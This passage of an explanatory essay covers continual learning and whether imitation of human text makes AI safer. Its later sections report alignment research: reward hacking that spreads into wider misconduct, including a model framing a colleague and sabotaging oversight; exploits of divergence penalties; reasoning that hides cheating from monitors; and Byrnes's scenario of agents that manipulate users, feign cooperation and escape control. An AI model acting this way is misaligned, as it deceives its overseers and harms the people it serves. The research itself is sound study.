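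*On-Policy Replay for Continual Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) instead mixes in the model's own answers to prompts from earlier tasks. When a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model learned a series of tasks without this replay, its score for retaining earlier ones was −13.93, where zero means no average loss. Replaying 10% of the earlier material improved the score to −0.65, and replaying 1% to −2.29. The method needs a store of old prompts, which is easy to keep for a few tasks but harder for everything a model learned in pretraining.

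Staying close to the starting policy preserves useful knowledge, but it also preserves human habits that an agent might do better to abandon. The experiments on forgetting treat any drop in scores on the old benchmarks as a loss, so they can't distinguish losing useful knowledge from dropping a habit that was worth dropping.

### Models that learn from use

Some commercial models already learn from what their users do. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, has a model called Tab that suggests the programmer's next edit. In September 2025 the company described how it trains Tab with reinforcement learning on users' reactions. In its example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and no suggestion earns 0. If a user will accept a suggestion with probability p, its expected reward is

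0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model should make the suggestion only if p is above 25%. Cursor reported that a new version made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Programmers accept or reject Tab's suggestions as part of their normal work, so this feedback meets Sutton's demand for a reward that is available in normal life. Javed counts both Tab and Cursor's larger model, Composer, as examples of continual learning. But he objects that the company pools data from many users and makes one update for everyone. He wants to teach his own copy something specific without having to "fight with 100,000 other people" over what it learns.

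Researchers have also tried updating a model for one problem at a time, which they call test-time training. In 2024 Ekin Akyürek and colleagues at MIT applied it to ARC, a set of visual puzzles that each come with a few solved examples. They generated variations of those examples, fine-tuned the model on them, and had it attempt the puzzle. An 8-billion-parameter model solved 53% of the puzzles in a public test set, and on some tests the method raised accuracy up to sixfold. The researchers trained a separate small set of weights for each puzzle. This avoids forgetting, but Sutton wants a model to accumulate knowledge, and here nothing it learned from one puzzle carried over to the next.

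SEAL, which Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT introduced in 2025, makes lasting updates to a model and uses reinforcement learning to improve them. The model reads a passage, writes its own study notes, and fine-tunes on them. It then answers questions without seeing the passage and is rewarded for notes that lead to better answers. Accuracy was 32.7% before any fine-tuning and 33.5% after fine-tuning on the passage itself. Using the model's notes raised accuracy to 39.7% before reinforcement learning and 47.0% after it. Patel suggested a similar approach after the Sutton interview, in which a model learns through reinforcement learning to use supervised fine-tuning as a tool. But as SEAL absorbed more passages in a row, its accuracy on earlier ones declined.

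#### A robot that starts by imitation

In November 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence described π\*0.6, which bears on Sutton's claim that mathematics is a special case. The system controls robots that make espresso, fold laundry and assemble boxes. Its developers started with a model pretrained on images and text, trained it on demonstrations by people operating robots, and then improved it with data from its own attempts.

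The developers also used those attempts to train a value function, which estimates how far the robot is from finishing the task. They labeled an action as good if it brought the robot closer to success than expected. They then trained the policy on both good and bad actions with their labels, and instructed it to produce good ones. On the hardest tasks, the robot more than doubled its successful completions per hour and failed roughly half as often. In one demonstration, it made espresso for 13 hours.

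A policy learned by imitation can therefore be a useful starting point in the physical world as well as in mathematics. The experiment doesn't show how well the robot would have learned without demonstrations. It also isn't continual learning in Sutton's sense, because the developers collected attempts in batches and retrained the model between them. People judged whether attempts had succeeded and reset the scene. They also sometimes took over to correct the robot, so some of the improvement came from further human examples.

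### Could context and memory be enough?

Many developers leave the weights unchanged and put new information in the model's context, or in notes it can look up later. One of the interviewers at Sequoia Capital suggested keeping general skills in the weights and knowledge of a particular user in the context. Patel thinks learning within the context already resembles human continual learning. He expects that if information could flow across longer stretches than the current limit allows, models might learn to use it with the same flexibility.

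The approach lets a developer add or delete a note without damaging anything else, and each note applies to only one user. It also works for more than stored facts. Lampinen and colleagues' agent, for example, worked out new causes without changing its weights.

Javed agrees that context can hold some of what an agent learns, but thinks the weights must change too. He gives the example of people who lose proprioception, the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet. This replaces a skill that had worked for decades, and a written note to watch their feet wouldn't be enough. Sutton makes a similar point about concepts. A language model forms new ones while its weights change during training, and he doesn't want that to happen only once.

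The answer probably depends on what the model has to learn. If a refund desk changes its deadline from Friday to Monday, one sentence in the context is enough. A robot with a worn motor may need thousands of small adjustments that nobody could write down. Many office tasks fall between these, and neither Javed's example nor Patel's comparison shows how many of them require changing the weights.

### Retrain or build on what exists?

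Javed told an interviewer that Oak Lab's algorithms could help today's language models, but that an existing model couldn't be switched over to them. The algorithms acquire knowledge and learn how to learn at the same time, for instance by finding a suitable step size for each weight, so a developer would have to train a new foundation model with them from scratch.

Javed blames the training algorithm rather than human text, since the new model could read the same web pages as the old one. This largely contradicts Sutton's claim that text can't supply prior knowledge. It also makes the practical disagreement more expensive to settle, because testing the algorithms at full scale would require paying for another large pretraining run. Javed expects the new approach to do worse than current models before it does better, and thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept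 this.

He gave no experiment showing that existing models can't be adapted. Continual backpropagation needs only a running score for each unit, which a developer could start computing for a network that is already trained. π\*0.6 and the fine-tuning experiments also show that ordinary pretrained networks can go through several rounds of further training. Javed could reply that a few rounds are much less than a lifetime of learning, and that Dohare and colleagues' networks also did well on their early tasks.

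In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel moved closer to Sutton on one point. He questioned the money companies spend on training models in prescribed skills, such as using a web browser or building financial models in Excel. If models will soon learn on the job, he argued, this training is pointless, and if they won't, human-level AI isn't close. He described a biologist whose work includes deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that it would be easy to train a model to do that. Patel argued that a human worker doesn't need a new training program for every such task, or for each laboratory's particular way of preparing slides.

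Patel accepts that it makes sense to build in widely used skills once, instead of having every copy learn them again. But the dilemma is still too strict, because a built-in skill can be a starting point for learning on the job, even if a better learner could eventually do without it. Patel himself used this reasoning when he defended pretraining against Sutton.

Patel expected companies to release what they would call continual learning in 2026, but thought that matching people at it might take another five to ten years. He credits the researcher Beren Millidge with the idea that agents might work in different jobs and send what they learn back to a shared model. Patel expects diminishing returns from this, since the millionth consulting agent may see little that the others missed. The big world hypothesis suggests otherwise, at least if the agents work in different parts of the world and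 have to keep up as each part changes.

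## Is a human starting point safer?

If imitation gives a model no goal, as Sutton argues, an agent's goals must come from its later rewards. This worries many people who work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems try to do what their designers intend. Some of them agree with much of what he says about language models but conclude that a model that imitates people is relatively safe, partly because it didn't learn its behaviour by pursuing a reward.

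### Rewards that adapt

Silver and Sutton expect agents to gain superhuman abilities mostly from experience, so they need rewards that keep these agents useful to people. Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies reinforcement learning agents, quotes their proposal at length in his April 2025 reply, *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*.

Under the proposal, a neural network bases the reward on measurements that suit the user's goal, such as heart rate, sleep and steps taken for "improve my fitness". The agent maximises this reward, and the user's feedback about their satisfaction corrects the network if it uses the wrong measurements. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a great deal of learning.

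Silver said on a DeepMind podcast that an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible might cover the world with them. If its overall goal were human well-being, he said, it would notice people's distress and change course. He added that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making this safe would take an enormous amount of research. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* reports that Silver and Sutton also argue that slow real-world steps such as medical studies would naturally limit reckless progress.

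### Byrnes's objection

Byrnes agrees that the most powerful AI will eventually come from reinforcement learning and not from language models. But he thinks the proposal would produce agents that don't care whether people live or die. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An agent can raise a measurement in ways its designer didn't intend. If the reward depends on a step counter, the agent could attach the counter to a paint shaker or force the user to exercise without rest.
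2. Including the user's feedback in the reward doesn't solve this, because a capable agent could pressure or manipulate the user into giving good feedback.
3. Adjusting the reward doesn't help if every reward function available would lead to dangerous behaviour when an agent maximised it.
4. Even a good reward may not produce good aims. An agent judges plans with its value function, which it learned from past rewards and which may be wrong about new kinds of plan. If the plan is to copy itself beyond its developers' control, a correction afterwards comes too late.
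5. Developers can currently switch off a misbehaving agent, change the reward and train it again. This stops working once an agent can foresee it and pretend to cooperate.

People's learned values can depart from reward, as in step 4. Someone may avoid an addictive drug even though their brain's reward system would favour taking it. Some people with an alcohol addiction even take disulfiram, a drug that makes drinking unpleasant. We are usually glad when people overrule their rewards, but if an agent did so, its programmer could no longer predict what it would aim for.

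Byrnes doesn't expect kindness to appear by itself. If you see Ahmed queue and get an ice cream, you learn how to get one, but you'll join the queue only if you want one. An agent could likewise learn exactly what people want without caring whether they get it. Most people also want to fit in and care about others, and Byrnes attributes this to a part of the brain's reward system that nobody yet understands. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he says that programmers write reward functions in code, not in ordinary language, so they can't just ask for kindness. He thinks a safe reward function probably exists, since some people are both capable and kind, but he says nobody has a convincing plan for one.

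The first three steps are persuasive, though the proposal they criticize is only a few paragraphs long. The case for catastrophe rests mainly on step 5, because without it developers could keep correcting failures as they appeared. Byrnes expects such corrections to work for quite a while, so the commercial success of these agents wouldn't be evidence against his prediction, and the prediction is hard to test in advance.

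One commenter suggested that reinforcement learning might leave an agent with many separate habits and aversions, as it seems to do in people, rather than a single plan to maximise reward. Another argued that agents that cheat can't become very capable. For example, an agent rewarded for scientific papers that only look good won't learn to do good science. Byrnes replied that people could delay the reward until they had checked the results, such as by waiting until the money was in the bank if the task were to earn a billion dollars. This might make an agent capable and profitable, but he thought it would cooperate only until it could seize control of the reward.

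### Characters learned from text

Byrnes makes an exception for today's language models. During pretraining, a model that reads the letter "a" becomes more likely to write "a" in the same context. A person who watches somebody skateboard doesn't automatically start skateboarding, and may be less likely to if they dislike the skateboarder. Sutton similarly argues that nobody gives a child the right muscle commands, but Byrnes uses this difference between models and people to explain why language models inherit human tendencies without being rewarded for them. He therefore takes a chatbot's apparent kindness as some evidence that it is kind. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* makes the same exception, on the grounds that imitation still supplies most of these models' abilities.

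*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out a theory of how this inheritance works. To predict text, a model has to represent the many kinds of people and fictional characters who might have written or spoken it. Later training selects and refines one of these characters, the Assistant, which answers users. The three researchers work at Anthropic and say that others had the idea before them.

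On this theory, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. If c is a character, x a prompt and y the answer that training rewards, then

P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) × P(y | x, c)

Suppose that a model initially treats the Assistant as a competent helper with a probability of 99% and as a saboteur with a probability of 1%. Without being asked, a helper writes insecure code 0.5% of the time and a saboteur 50% of the time. After one example of insecure code, the probability of a saboteur becomes

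(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.005) ≈ 0.50

If the user had asked for insecure code and both characters would have written it, the probability would stay at 1%. Actual training changes the weights gradually, and Marks and colleagues think it is too strong to say that training is purely this kind of updating.

In a real experiment that resembles this example, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models also began to express a wish to harm people. The researchers called this emergent misalignment. When the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code, the models didn't become broadly misaligned. This is good evidence for the theory, because the code was the same and only what it implied about the writer had changed.

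Marks and colleagues also describe a study by Wang and colleagues that found a pattern of activity inside OpenAI's GPT-4o that strongly controlled emergent misalignment. Researchers could increase or reduce the bad behaviour by strengthening or weakening the pattern. The same pattern was active when the model read quotes from morally questionable characters, which suggests that the training had drawn on characters the model already knew.

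Some of those characters are bad examples. In one test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with words about hiding a "secret goal", and the model continued with a plan to make paperclips. Marks and colleagues think Claude's later training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged this goal, which is common in stories about AI. Tice and colleagues found in 2026 that adding descriptions of well-behaved AI systems to the pretraining text made the finished assistant behave better, while adding descriptions of harmful ones made it behave worse.

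One experiment shows that later training does more than choose which character the model plays. In it, a user's message said that a coin toss would decide whether the user asked about a probability problem or asked for help poisoning a city's water supply. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to continue the user's text, it gave the result leading to the harmless request a probability of 88%, and the other result 1%. In similar tests, the base model usually gave the two results about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had somehow affected the model's predictions outside the Assistant's replies.

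Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may have spread into other text, and they explain many odd mistakes as failures to portray the character well. These explanations are plausible, but they make the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone.

If the theory is even roughly right, imitation supplies more of an agent's eventual goals than Sutton allows. A base model may have no goal of its own, but it can represent people who do, and later training can draw on those representations. Developers may then be able to train a kind assistant without defining kindness in a reward function.

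### Close to the imitator but far from people

Developers often try to keep a model's human tendencies by penalising its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base policy, but that policy only approximates how people behave.

Suppose human refund agents never read out another customer's card number, but a model that imitates them does so with probability 0.001. The model is still a good imitation, because the agents' divergence from it is only −ln 0.999, or about 0.001. Reinforcement learning could then raise that probability to 1. The resulting model's divergence from the imitator would be only ln(1/0.001), or about 6.9, but its divergence from the human agents would be infinite.

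In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove that this problem can persist however much data the imitator has. Their ideal imitator has watched trusted people act and considers every computable hypothesis about how those people behave. Each hypothesis gets a starting weight of 2 to the power of −L, where L is the length of its program in bits, so simpler hypotheses start with more weight.

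Let E be an event that hasn't happened before, U the agent's measure of success, and v any expected level of success below the best possible. When E happens, there is a policy that does better than v and whose total divergence from the imitator is less than

[d + K(U) + K(E) + K(vξ)] / log 2

K is the length of the shortest program that specifies something, ξ is the probability the imitator gives to everything that has happened so far, and d is a small constant. The limit covers the rest of the agent's life and doesn't grow if that life is longer.

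The proof adds an exception to each hypothesis about the people. For example, "the refund agents are honest" becomes "the refund agents are honest until the first refund of exactly £1,000, and then do whatever raises their score". If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the new hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the original's weight. Both hypotheses make the same predictions until that refund, so no amount of earlier data can distinguish them. When the refund arrives, the agent can switch to maximising its score, and the penalty for switching is limited however long it continues.

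More training data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that haven't happened yet, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare the problem to that of self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions even after training on enormous datasets.

The theorem shows that a high-scoring policy exists within the limit, but not that training will find it. No computer could run the ideal imitator exactly. The result is alarming only if a near-perfect score requires harmful behaviour, such as taking control of the reward. If developers could use the trusted people's exact policy as the base, the penalty would work much better, because any action with a probability of 0 under that policy would stay at 0.

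#### A silent teacher

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens in practice by training an agent built on the language model Mixtral to play a teacher. The base model played the student, and the agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded positive. They limited the agent's total divergence to 10 or 20 over a 256-token conversation.

The agent learned to send empty messages. The student often sent an empty reply, which counted as neutral and earned the agent 0.5 out of 1. The first few empty messages used up much of the agent's allowed divergence from the base model. After that, the base model assigned a high probability to more empty messages, so continuing to send them added very little divergence.

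With a divergence of 10, an agent can always do something the base model would do only once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers repeatedly ignore a student even that often, so the agent had probably moved further from people than from the base model. In comparisons of the conversations, GPT-3.5 picked the base model's teacher over the agent's 84.7% of the time with the smaller limit and 88.7% with the larger one. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total limit, so a low average divergence per token is not very reassuring.

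This was a small experiment with a crude reward, and the resulting behavior, a teacher staying silent, was not catastrophic. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test their claim that policies with near-maximal reward tend to be simple. But it does show that an agent can exploit a language model's tendency to continue a pattern, even one that people rarely follow.

They propose a more cautious imitator. It gives an action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis assigns to it. If three such hypotheses give an action probabilities of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the imitator uses 0. The probabilities of all the actions may then add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. With high probability, limiting an agent's divergence from this imitator also limits its divergence from the trusted people. However, nobody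 knows how to build a practical version.

### When cheating spreads

Reinforcement learning can also bring out the worse characters a model has learned from text. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's own training environments later misbehaved in unrelated tests. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom, describes an attempt at the UK AI Security Institute to reproduce this with Olmo 3 and GPT-OSS models.

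Researchers deliberately left flaws in a set of programming tasks. For instance, a program could pass by exiting with a success code before the tests ran. In one version, the prompt described these tricks and included an instruction not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most settings. In another, the models were trained on made-up documents about the tricks before reinforcement learning, and only the Olmo models learned to use them.

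Wider misconduct was much less consistent. One small Olmo model framed a colleague in 65% of cases in one test, but its average misconduct rate across all tests was 12.8%. In two of the four models, reading the documents had already increased misconduct before reinforcement learning began, so cheating for reward can't explain all of it.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues also found that a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained to cheat scored higher on a test of sabotaging oversight. The persona theory could explain this, because a character who cheats on tests is more likely to be dishonest in other ways. A learner that had never read about dishonest people might cheat on its programming tasks without changing its other behavior. Starting from human text can therefore make a narrow fault spread, although the experiments in which the insecure code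 was requested suggest that developers can sometimes prevent this.

Golechha and colleagues also found that models trained with the divergence penalty still learned to cheat, but their written reasoning more often described an honest attempt to solve the problem. Models trained without the penalty mentioned the trick more openly and misbehaved more in other tests. So the penalty may have reduced the wider misconduct while making the cheating harder to detect. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its newest model's written reasoning had become harder to monitor.

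### Will the human influence last?

Marks and colleagues think the safety of a human starting point depends on how much later training adds. If reinforcement learning mostly brings out abilities a model already has, the model will probably keep using the characters it learned from text. They cite evidence on both sides. One study found that language models struggled to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models seemed to acquire new abilities when trained on difficult chess puzzles.

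They expect much longer training to allow goals that don't belong to any human-like character. Suppose a company rewards a model for keeping users engaged. The model might learn to switch between characters until it found one that held the user's attention, even if none of the characters cared about engagement. The goal of engagement would then belong to the system that chose the character, and studying the characters alone wouldn't reveal it.

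Marks and colleagues haven't noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, although developers greatly increased later training that year. This is an informal judgement, and they think the theory could plausibly become much less useful. Byrnes wrote in April 2025 that reinforcement learning for reasoning was already producing a small but growing amount of ruthless behaviour. Both accounts give developers a reason to preserve the human prior, for instance by adding better examples of AI behaviour to the training text, and a reason not to rely on it as the share of reinforcement learning grows.

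The prior is hardest to preserve where reinforcement learning could achieve the most. Silver and Sutton want agents to discover effective strategies that people don't understand. Byrnes points out that some of Silver's colleagues at DeepMind describe such strategies in similar terms but treat them as a danger. A model of human behaviour may assign a very low probability to both a brilliant new proof and a new way to tamper with the reward. A penalty for deviating from that model would then discourage both, because it depends only on how likely an action is, not on whether it is harmful.
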